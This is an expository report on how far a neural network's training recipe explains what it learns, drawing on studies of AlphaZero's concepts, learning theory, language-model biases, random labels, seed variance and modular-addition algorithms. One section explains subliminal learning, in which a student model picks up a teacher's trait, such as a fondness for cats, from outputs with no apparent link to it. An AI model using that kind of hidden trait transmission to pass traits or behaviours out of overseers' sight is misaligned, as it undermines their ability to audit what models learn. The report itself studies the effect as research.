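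*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of language. It calls the search for rules inside a network nonsensical, because people trained the network on examples that weren't expressed as rules and asked for statistical efficiency rather than elegance. But the form of the training data doesn't settle whether a network follows a rule. The training examples for XOR aren't expressed as rules either, and network A still follows one, which is to add the inputs and then subtract twice any excess over 1.

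### Being able to build and being able to foresee

Being able to build a network is one test of understanding it. Chirimuuta borrows a different test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, by which scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. The neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli use much the same test.

Knowing the training recipe is enough to answer some questions. An engineer can say, without training anything, that a step size of 1,000 will probably ruin a run. But most questions about a finished network can't be answered this way, such as which photographs it will mislabel, or whether it recognises cows partly by the grass around them. An engineer who saw cows on grass in the training data could suspect that the network relies on the grass, but would have to examine the network to confirm it.

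Lillicrap and Kording's practical argument therefore supports only the conclusion that, in 2019, the recipe was the best guide to making the next network, which is narrower than their title suggests. They wanted neuroscientists to conclude that studying learning would be more productive than studying connections, and this may be sound advice for a brain that nobody can fully record. But their argument doesn't show that we can learn more about an existing network from its recipe than from its weights.

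### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its training recipe is short and contains no human strategy, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* recovered many human chess concepts from its activations. A later study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

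AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. The researchers took positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the activations along the continuation AlphaZero chose, z⁺, with those along worse ones, z⁻. They then searched for a list of numbers v, mostly zeros, such that v · z⁺ was higher than v · z⁻ throughout the sequence. They treated each such v, a direction in the space of activations, as a candidate for a concept that motivates the plan. They also searched for directions with the opposite pattern, which could represent something the plan avoids.

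To filter the candidate concepts, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating each concept. They trained it on some of these positions and checked whether it improved on others it hadn't seen. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could reconstruct them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games could.

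Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
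|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster played a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop elsewhere to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn move weakened the black king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that would otherwise have lost the game.

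Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Only four players took part, some puzzles may have been harder than others, and studying AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A control group studying random AlphaZero positions would have helped separate this effect from learning the concepts. The researchers made that comparison with the early version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from the concept positions than from random ones.

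Despite these doubts, the study is evidence against treating the recipe as the limit of understanding. The researchers could identify these plans from the activations, but not from the rules of chess, the loss and the learning rule. But the study doesn't refute the compressibility argument, because nobody produced a short description of the concepts. The researchers' attempts are vague, and they admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students usually do. Either they gained some understanding without a compact description, which Lillicrap and Kording thought nobody had yet managed, or they learned to imitate AlphaZero's choices without understanding them.

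### An intermediate language

Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether people can ever understand trained networks. They say that people may one day find an intermediate language for describing them, and they set a demanding test for it. The test is that someone who knew the language could write a program that directly constructs a powerful network for recognising images or playing Go, without training. They also consider the possibility that researchers might prove such understanding impossible, or that only a superhuman intelligence could achieve it.

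The training code is only 100 lines long because it uses a software library in which a single command can create a whole layer. The same program would be enormous if written out as processor instructions. The length of a description therefore depends on the language used, and one possible reason nobody can find a short description of a trained network is that nobody has yet invented the terms needed to write one.

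Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words. They cite the AlphaZero study, which Kim also worked on, to argue that machines have concepts people lack. A useful new word would capture more detail than a record of a network's behaviour but less than a full account of its circuits. They think a complete circuit map wouldn't be enough, and point out that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system, but the map alone hasn't shown them how it works.

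They tested the idea by adding new words to a language model and training only the list of numbers that represents each word, leaving the model's existing weights unchanged. One new word let them control the length of the model's replies, and another made the replies more varied. A third was meant to capture what counts as a good answer by the model's own measure. People can combine these short words with ordinary language, but being able to ask for a longer reply doesn't explain what makes the model stop.

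## The case that a theory of training can explain the result

Training code specifies a calculation, and people can sometimes work out the result of a calculation without running it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers are starting to do this for neural networks. It calls the emerging theory learning mechanics, after the branch of physics that describes how objects move under forces. In training, the weights are the moving object and the gradient acts as the force.

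Deep learning researchers specify the equations of training in advance and can measure whatever happens during it, whereas physicists usually have to infer their equations from observations. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not hidden information. Billions of weights interact during training, and nobody has a simple description of the data.

### Two weights and one training example

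With only two weights, we can work out the result of training by hand. Take a model with no hidden units that turns the input (x₁, x₂) into the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is the input (1, 2) with target 5, so the loss is

L = ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)²

Any pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the example perfectly. There are infinitely many such pairs, and they all have the same loss, just as networks A and B did in the XOR example.

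The learning rule does distinguish between them. If e is the overshoot, w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, backpropagation gives a derivative of e for w₁ and 2e for w₂. Every step of gradient descent therefore moves w₂ twice as far as w₁. From (0, 0), the weights can reach only points of the form (t, 2t), and the one that fits the example is (1, 2). From (3, 0), they can reach only points of the form (3 + t, 2t), so training ends at (3.4, 0.8). A step size of 0.1 halves the overshoot at each step, and any other step size below 0.4 leads to the same two endpoints.

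For the new input (1, 0), the output is just w₁, so one model predicts 1 and the other 3.4. We can explain both numbers completely, because in each case gradient descent found the perfect fit closest to its starting point. *Direction Matters* (2020) gives the general argument for linear models. Every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent can't move the weights in a direction perpendicular to all the inputs. Researchers call this tendency to reach one of many equally good solutions an implicit bias, because it isn't written into the loss.

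The result depends on more than the learning rule. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the training setup and keeping the rest as in the first run.

| Change to the first run | Final w₁ and w₂ | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Start at (3, 0) | 3.4 and 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Train on the input (2, 1), still with target 5 | 2 and 1 | 2 |
| Move both weights by the same amount at each step | 1.67 and 1.67 | 1.67 |
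| Write the weights as squares, u₁² and u₂², and start both u₁ and u₂ at 0.1 | 0.16 and 2.42 | 0.16 |

The last row changes the architecture and assumes very small steps. The derivatives for u₁ and u₂ each contain the parameter itself as a factor, so the larger parameter grows faster and w₂ becomes much larger than w₁. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) derives the resulting bias for a whole family of models rewritten in this way. Backpropagation computed correct gradients in all five runs, so explaining any of these outputs also requires the data, the starting point, the architecture and the update rule.

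Adding even one ReLU makes the answer more complicated. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that the perfect fit with the smallest weights may depend on only some of the training examples, and that the data can affect which ones. For typical high-dimensional data, the paper describes only approximately how close gradient descent comes to that fit.

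### How a linear network learns its data

A deep linear network has hidden layers but no ReLUs or other nonlinear functions. It can compute only what a single layer could, but it learns differently because the weights of its layers are multiplied together. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives a formula for the whole course of training in a network with one hidden layer.

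They split the training data into modes. A mode pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the data connect the two. Suppose a network has one input unit each for a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Four of its outputs should be 1 for the animals and −1 for the plants. Two more should be 1 for the canary, −1 for the salmon and 0 for the plants. These data have two modes. The first separates animals from plants and has strength 4, and the second separates the canary from the salmon and has strength 2.

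For each mode, let a be the strength of the connection from its input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the strength from the hidden layer to its output pattern. The network has fully learned the mode when the product ab equals s. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

τ · da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ · db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t counts passes through the training data and τ is 1 divided by the step size. The factor b in the first equation comes from the backward pass, which multiplies the error by the weight above. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab follows

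τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u)

and the solution is

u(t) = s · e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

where u₀ is the value of u at the start. While u is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, so a mode that is twice as strong grows at twice the rate. The time needed to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithm.

With a step size of 0.001 and u₀ = 0.001, the network in the example has learned half of the difference between animals and plants after about 1,040 passes. By then it has learned only 3% of the difference between the canary and the salmon, and it takes about 1,900 passes in total to learn half of that. Saxe and colleagues connect this with the way infants learn broad categories before narrow ones.

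The formula is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the training steps are tiny, and the starting weights keep the modes from interfering with each other. It was still a reasonable approximation when Saxe and colleagues simulated networks with small random starting weights. When they trained a network with curved activation functions on the same task, which had 32 items arranged in a family tree, its modes grew in a similar way, but they warned that this similarity probably depends on the problem.

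The solution determines what function the network computes at every moment of training, but not what each hidden unit does. If we rotate the pattern of hidden activations and adjust the weights on both sides to compensate, the formula still holds. The starting weights determine which rotation occurs, so anyone who wants to know what a particular hidden unit responds to has to look at the starting or final weights, even in this case, which is one of the best understood in the theory.

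The equations also imply that a² − b² stays constant throughout training, and Simon and colleagues report that similar constants exist in networks with ReLUs. We can use this to predict the weights that the first small network in this report would have reached. It started with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, so w₂² − w₁² was 8.75. To fit its training example, it needed w₁ · w₂ = 0.5. The only positive weights that meet both conditions are about 0.169 and 2.963, so gradient descent with very small steps must end there. The actual step of size 0.01 changed the difference between the squares only slightly, to 8.74.

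### From linear networks to learned algorithms

A linear network always computes its output by multiplying the input by fixed numbers, so a theory of its training can't explain why a network learns one algorithm rather than another. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to an explanation by studying two-layer nonlinear networks that start from small weights. The loss of such a network tends to fall in steps. While the loss is flat, the inactive units slowly turn towards useful directions. Then one of them grows rapidly, the network gains a feature, and the loss drops. The paper approximates training by alternating between these two processes.

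The theory describes the full course of training for networks with quadratic activation functions that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. These networks learn Fourier features, waves that repeat around the clock, starting with those that have the largest coefficients. The theory predicts both which internal features the network will use and how well it will perform.

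In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to longer calculations, such as combining a series of rotations. They prove that two-layer networks again learn the task one component at a time, in an order set by how the inputs are encoded. But to learn it perfectly, such a network needs a number of hidden units that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. They also design deeper networks that perform the task with far fewer resources by combining neighbouring items first, but this doesn't prove that training would find such a network.

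These results come closer than any others described here to deriving a specific learned algorithm from a training recipe. They concern shallow networks and tasks whose mathematics people already understood completely. Nobody can write down the structure of everyday language in the same way, so the method doesn't yet extend to chatbots.

### Limits, laws and settings

Solvable cases like these are one of five kinds of evidence Simon and colleagues give that a theory is coming. Another is that some networks become simpler when we imagine them as infinitely large. If the layers are infinitely wide, a theorist can follow the hidden units as a population instead of one by one. Physicists derive the gas law this way, and it still describes a finite amount of gas, such as a litre of air.

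The limit also revealed two kinds of training. In lazy training, the weights hardly move, but their tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The hidden units keep responding to much the same things as at the start. In rich training, they develop new features. The difference also appears in finite networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to match one with three. They multiplied the larger network's output by a fixed number, which determined whether its features came to resemble the smaller network's. With a multiplier of 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

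Another part of the evidence is a set of simple laws that researchers first found by measurement. The best known are scaling laws, by which a network's loss on new data falls predictably as engineers add weights, data or computation. No theory can yet predict how steep the fall will be across realistic settings. A further law relates the step size to the curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes along the direction of travel. In the two-weight example, the curvature is 5, and a step size above 2/5 makes the overshoot grow instead of shrink. In large networks, the curvature changes during training. When engineers use all the data for each step, it typically rises to about 2 divided by the step size, then hovers there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

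Theory has been most useful to engineers in choosing training settings. Under the usual scaling of weights and step sizes, the best step size changes as a network gets wider. A theory of very wide networks suggests a different scaling that keeps the best step size nearly constant, so engineers can tune a small network with little compute and reuse the settings on a large one. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that differently trained networks often develop similar representations, though this depends on how researchers measure similarity.

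Together, the five kinds of evidence make a good case that training has regularities worth explaining. They are weaker evidence for a single theory, because each solvable model relies on a different simplification and nobody has a unified account of deep, nonlinear learning. Simon and colleagues list finding one as an open problem and expect progress on it within a decade.

### What the theory would describe

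Simon and colleagues want a theory that predicts mostly aggregate quantities, such as the loss, the curvature and broad properties of the hidden representations. They don't expect it to predict every weight, and compare a theory that did to a map as large as the world. They also want accurate predictions of what usually happens, rather than guarantees that hold even in the worst case.

This partly answers Lillicrap and Kording's objection that weights, unlike gas molecules, aren't interchangeable. An average over units can predict the loss without describing any single unit. But that average doesn't show whether a network recognises cows by the grass around them.

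Simon and colleagues look to mechanistic interpretability for such questions, because the meanings of features are hard to capture in equations. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology.

In this division of labour, interpretability researchers find features and circuits, and theorists explain how training produces them. For example, researchers who examined trained networks drew attention to the Fourier features in modular addition, and theorists later derived the order in which those features appear. Theorists could also test assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on, such as the idea that features are directions in activation space. They would first need a precise definition of a feature, which Simon and colleagues say the field lacks.

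Some sceptics point out that people have sought a theory of deep learning for decades without finding it. Simon and colleagues reply that successful large networks are recent, that experiments are now quick and cheap, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Other sceptics consider language models far too complicated for a theory, but Simon and colleagues answer that a partial theory can still help, as the work on step sizes already has. Others think the field really needs a theory of data. Simon and colleagues agree that one is necessary, but add that a theory of learning must still explain how a network picks up the structure in the data.

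They also consider the suggestion that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. They expect people and AI systems to make the breakthroughs together, and argue that human overseers will need a theory they can follow themselves.

These replies show that the project is reasonable, but not that it will succeed. The reply about language models is the weakest for this report's purposes, because a theory that helps engineers set the step size may explain nothing about what the resulting model has learned.

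### Predicting a language model's mistakes

Some predictions about large language models can be made from the training task and the data alone. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected that learning mainly by predicting the next word of internet text would affect a model's answers even on tasks that have nothing to do with probability.

One of their tasks was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet. Every coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter how common the decoded sentence is. McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule to explain why it might matter to a language model. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

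P(input | output) × P(output)

If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer. Suppose instead that it knows the cipher imperfectly, and the correct answer matches the coded message ten times as well as some wrong answer. If the wrong answer is a hundred times as common in ordinary text, its product is ten times as large as the correct answer's. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it calculated these two factors separately, not that it does so.

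They also predicted that models would do better on common versions of a task than on rare versions of the same difficulty, and that the probability of the input would matter less than that of the output. To test the predictions, they took ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some words to make them less likely, and then shuffled the words to make them less likely still. GPT-4, then a leading model, gave these results:

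| Task | Accuracy in the more probable case | Accuracy in the less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message shifted by 13 letters | 51% for likely sentences | 13% for unlikely word sequences |
| Reverse the order of a list of words | 97% for likely answers | 53% for unlikely answers |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% for the usual rules | 23% for a rare variant |
| Encode a message by shifting 13 letters | 21% for likely inputs | 11% for unlikely inputs |

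Shifts of 13 are common online because people use them to hide spoilers, while shifts of 12 are rare. When given the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The answer is fluent English and almost entirely wrong, which is the kind of mistake the theory predicts.

In a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an OpenAI model that was also trained to solve problems step by step. It did much better on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. On some tasks, the effect appeared only in how much intermediate text o1 wrote. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms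 from either the first or the second letters of words, but it wrote far more for the rarer, second-letter version.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports something similar in the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which often expressed doubt about their decodings because the results didn't make sense in English. All these models are now old, and newer ones may make too few errors on such simple tasks for the effect to show.

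The original predictions are impressive because they concern working language models and followed from the training task before anyone ran the tests. But they reveal little about the algorithm a model learns. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* places this work at Marr's computational level, which covers the problem a system solves rather than the steps it takes. For example, in the follow-up, McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1's bias could arise as it writes text or as it chooses between possible lines of reasoning, but its accuracy scores aren't enough to tell which.

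The prediction doesn't depend on backpropagation either, because any method that trained an imperfect model to predict internet text should produce a similar bias. The prediction is therefore robust, but it also can't be used to distinguish between networks that learned different algorithms from the same text.

### A student that learns from unrelated outputs

A different result, subliminal learning, depends directly on the gradient and the starting weights. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025: one model picks up a trait from another by training on outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a version in which researchers tell a "teacher" language model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model then trains on those numbers, which contain no references to cats. When asked for its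 favourite animal, the student sometimes answers that it loves cats.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a simpler case, and the two-weight model shows why it holds. The teacher starts at (0, 0) and takes one step of size 0.1 on the example with input (1, 2) and target 5, which moves it to (0.5, 1). The student also starts at (0, 0), but trains only to match the teacher's output for the input (1, 0), which is 0.5. One step of size 0.1 moves the student to (0.05, 0). Its output for (1, 2), an input it was not trained on, rises from 0 to 0.05, slightly closer to the target of 5.

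If the student starts at (3, 0) instead, training it to match the teacher's 0.5 lowers w₁ to 2.75. Its output for (1, 2) then falls from 3 to 2.75, further from the target. The earlier student moved closer to the target because it shared the teacher's starting point.

For a general network, let d be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of derivatives of the outputs the student copies, with one column for each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. With a squared loss, the backward pass multiplies this difference by the transpose of J, so the student's first step is

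step = η · JᵀJd

To find out whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

d · step = η · |Jd|²

A squared length is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. If the teacher took a single small gradient step on some loss, the student's first step can't raise that loss, apart from terms that vanish faster than the step size. This holds whatever inputs the student trains on. If Jd is zero, though, the outputs don't reflect what the teacher learned, and the student doesn't move.

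The theorem covers a first step near a shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that it doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep moving the student toward the teacher. Training the teacher longer strengthens the signal at first, but it can also move the teacher so far from the starting point that the student recovers a smaller share of what the teacher learned.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their networks had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same weights, saw only images of random noise, and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. The student then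 recognised 55% of real digits on average across 100 seeds, compared with about 10% for guessing.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the one that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but on 78% of steps they pointed slightly in the same direction. When the researchers removed the part of the student's gradient that would have improved digit recognition, the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This is strong evidence that the slight alignment caused the learning.

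Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, traced the effect through the network's layers. The extra outputs and the digit outputs have separate final weights but share the hidden layers, so a student that adjusts the hidden layers to match one set also changes the other. Their analysis predicts that more extra outputs will transmit more of what the teacher learned, and that random noise will work better than real images because noise affects all of the hidden features, while real images may affect only some. Li and colleagues confirmed these predictions in experiments, though their strict guarantee again covers only one training step. Over many steps, the helpful term remains, but other terms are added to it.

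The theorem explains much less about language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three models with seven or eight billion weights each. None picked up the trait when the researchers trained all the weights. The trait appeared when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, together with an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss without producing the trait. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, so it can't by itself explain why the trait appeared only with an adaptive optimiser. However, the experiments don't contradict the theorem, because it allows the student's movement to be too small to notice.

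Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same conditions applied. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. This fits the idea that the signal depends on details of the weights the two models share rather than on the text's meaning.

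Even where the theorem applies, it compares the student with the teacher without describing what either has learned. It would hold equally well for a teacher that recognised digits by their outlines and for one that relied on a few pixels.

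## Does the training recipe fix what is learned?

A complete training recipe, including the seed, determines every weight and therefore everything the network learns. But people who say they know how a network was trained usually mean that they know the data, the architecture and the learning rule, and few expect the seed to matter. We can find out how much each ingredient contributes by changing it alone.

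### True labels and random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again, with the same learning rule and settings. One cat might now be labeled a ship and another a frog, so the labels contained no pattern that could help the networks classify new photographs.

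| Network | Weights | True labels: training photos | True labels: new photos | Random labels: training photos | Random labels: new photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 100% | 86% | 100% | 10% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | 100% | 76% | 99.8% | 10% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 100% | 52% | 100% | 10% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 100% | 51% | 99.3% | 11% |

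The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, whereas guessing would get 10% right, and training took only a small multiple of the usual time. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories, with settings that had not been adjusted for the task.

These results undermined the standard explanation of why trained networks work on new data. If a family of models is too limited to fit random labels, then one that fits the real labels has probably found a real pattern. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family can fit random labels on average. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so the theory gives no guarantee about performance on new data. Another explanation relied on uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the trained model. But uniform stability is a property of the learning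 algorithm and doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish networks that generalise from those that don't.

Engineers also use regularisation, a set of methods that discourage overly complicated fits. It helps, but not enough to explain the difference. Inception recognised 89% of new photographs with two common kinds of regularisation switched on, and 86% with both off.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. The first d weights place the examples at different points along a line. Each hidden unit switches on just before one of these points, so its output weight can correct the network's output for that example without changing the outputs for examples to its left. Network A in the XOR example works this way, with the sum of the inputs as the position along the line.

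The algorithm and architecture were identical in both sets of runs, so they can't explain on their own why one Inception network recognises 86% of new photographs and the other 10%. The training data isn't a sufficient explanation either. The same network could learn the true labels of one batch of photographs together with random labels for a second batch, and its weights would then fit the first batch perfectly but be useless on the second. Gradient descent on the first batch alone doesn't reach such weights, even though their loss on that batch would be equally low. Generalisation therefore depends on how the learning process and the data interact.

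*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as a learning algorithm that "does not have a simple model class, yet generalizes well". In benign interpolation, a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well. This can happen even in a linear model. Suppose there are 99 training examples, with targets scattered around 6, and all the weights start at zero. One shared input is 1 for every example, and each training example also has a private input that is 1 for that example and 0 for all others. Each step of gradient descent changes the shared weight by the sum of the changes to the private weights. The shared weight therefore ends at the sum of the targets divided by 100, which is 5.94 if the targets average 6, and each private weight ends at the difference between its example's target and the shared weight. The model fits all 99 examples exactly, including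 the noise, and predicts 5.94 for a new example.

If the targets are random numbers that average zero, the same procedure fits them just as exactly. The shared weight then ends at zero, and everything the model has learned is in private weights that don't affect new examples. Large networks don't separate patterns from noise this neatly, but the example shows why an algorithm that can memorise can still find a pattern when there is one.

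Some of what a network learns comes from its inputs, whatever the labels are. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on photographs with random labels can help a network learn a later task with new photographs. It can also hurt, because the later layers become too specialised to the random labels.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times, changing only the random seed. BERT is a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuning continued its training on a new task. The seed determined only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer that gives the answer.

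The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On new sentence pairs from the same collection, MNLI, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two networks gave the same answer to 93% of the pairs. All 100 networks got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used a test called HANS, which can reveal whether a network relies on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second if it contains all of the second sentence's words. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for every pair below.

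| First sentence | Sentence that doesn't follow | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
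| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would give 50%. Any two of these networks would score about the same on ordinary sentences, yet one might get two thirds of the first kind of pair right and the other none. The recipe still produced some results reliably whatever the seed, including failures. All 100 networks failed on passive sentences, and their scores were fairly consistent in five of the test's six main categories.

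Later research suggests that the networks used different methods. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that made some use of grammar and another that treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. The two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, where the weights are the position and the loss is the height.

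Test scores can exaggerate the effect of the seed because a test contains a limited number of examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT on a different task, 1,000 times each. For the smaller one, the test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation of the networks' true error rates was only 0.21 points. For the larger one, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation was real. Small differences between seeds may therefore come from the limited test set, but it can't plausibly explain scores that range from 0% to 66%.

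D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. They distinguish this from a fault in the data. In one case of faulty data, doctors had marked the skin lesions they found suspicious, and a network trained to diagnose lesions relied on the surgical ink. The ink helped on the training data, so we would expect a new seed to produce a network with the same flaw. In an underspecified process, by contrast, the data support several methods about equally well, and different seeds can produce networks with different flaws.

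D'Amour and colleagues varied arbitrary training details, such as the random seed, in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records. The resulting networks scored about the same on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, such as comparing groups of patients or altering the images. A company that stress-tests one network therefore can't assume that another network from the same process will pass.

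### The clock and the pizza

Differences in behaviour are easier to measure than differences in algorithm, but in small arithmetic tasks researchers can identify the algorithm too. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, in this case one with 59 hours instead of 12. The networks were small transformers, the type behind most language models. Transformers use attention, which adjusts how strongly each part of the input influences the others. Attention can multiply activations by one another, which ordinary layers can't do directly.

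Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they fixed at a constant value. Both models represented the numbers as points on circles. The standard model used trigonometry to add the angles of the two numbers, a method they call the Clock algorithm. The constant-attention model used a method nobody had described before, which they named the Pizza algorithm.

The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all make 8, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 4 and 10. Each sum has its own line, so the network can compute the sum from the line the midpoint falls on. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10.

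Each algorithm gives every possible answer c a score and picks the highest. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores for a + b are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when they are opposite each other on the circle. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the network with constant attention, its accuracy fell to 33%, and it got every sum wrong for certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it reached 91%, while the standard transformer still scored 100%.

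Backpropagation also helped tell the algorithms apart. The Pizza algorithm depends only on the sum of the two points, so moving either point has the same effect on the output, and the derivatives for both should match. The average similarity between these derivatives was 99% for the network with constant attention and 33% for the standard transformer.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention gradually. At a certain strength, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Every network in these comparisons added perfectly, so nobody could have identified its algorithm from its accuracy. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which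 the researchers didn't analyse in detail.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of units similarly narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining the groups leaves only one.

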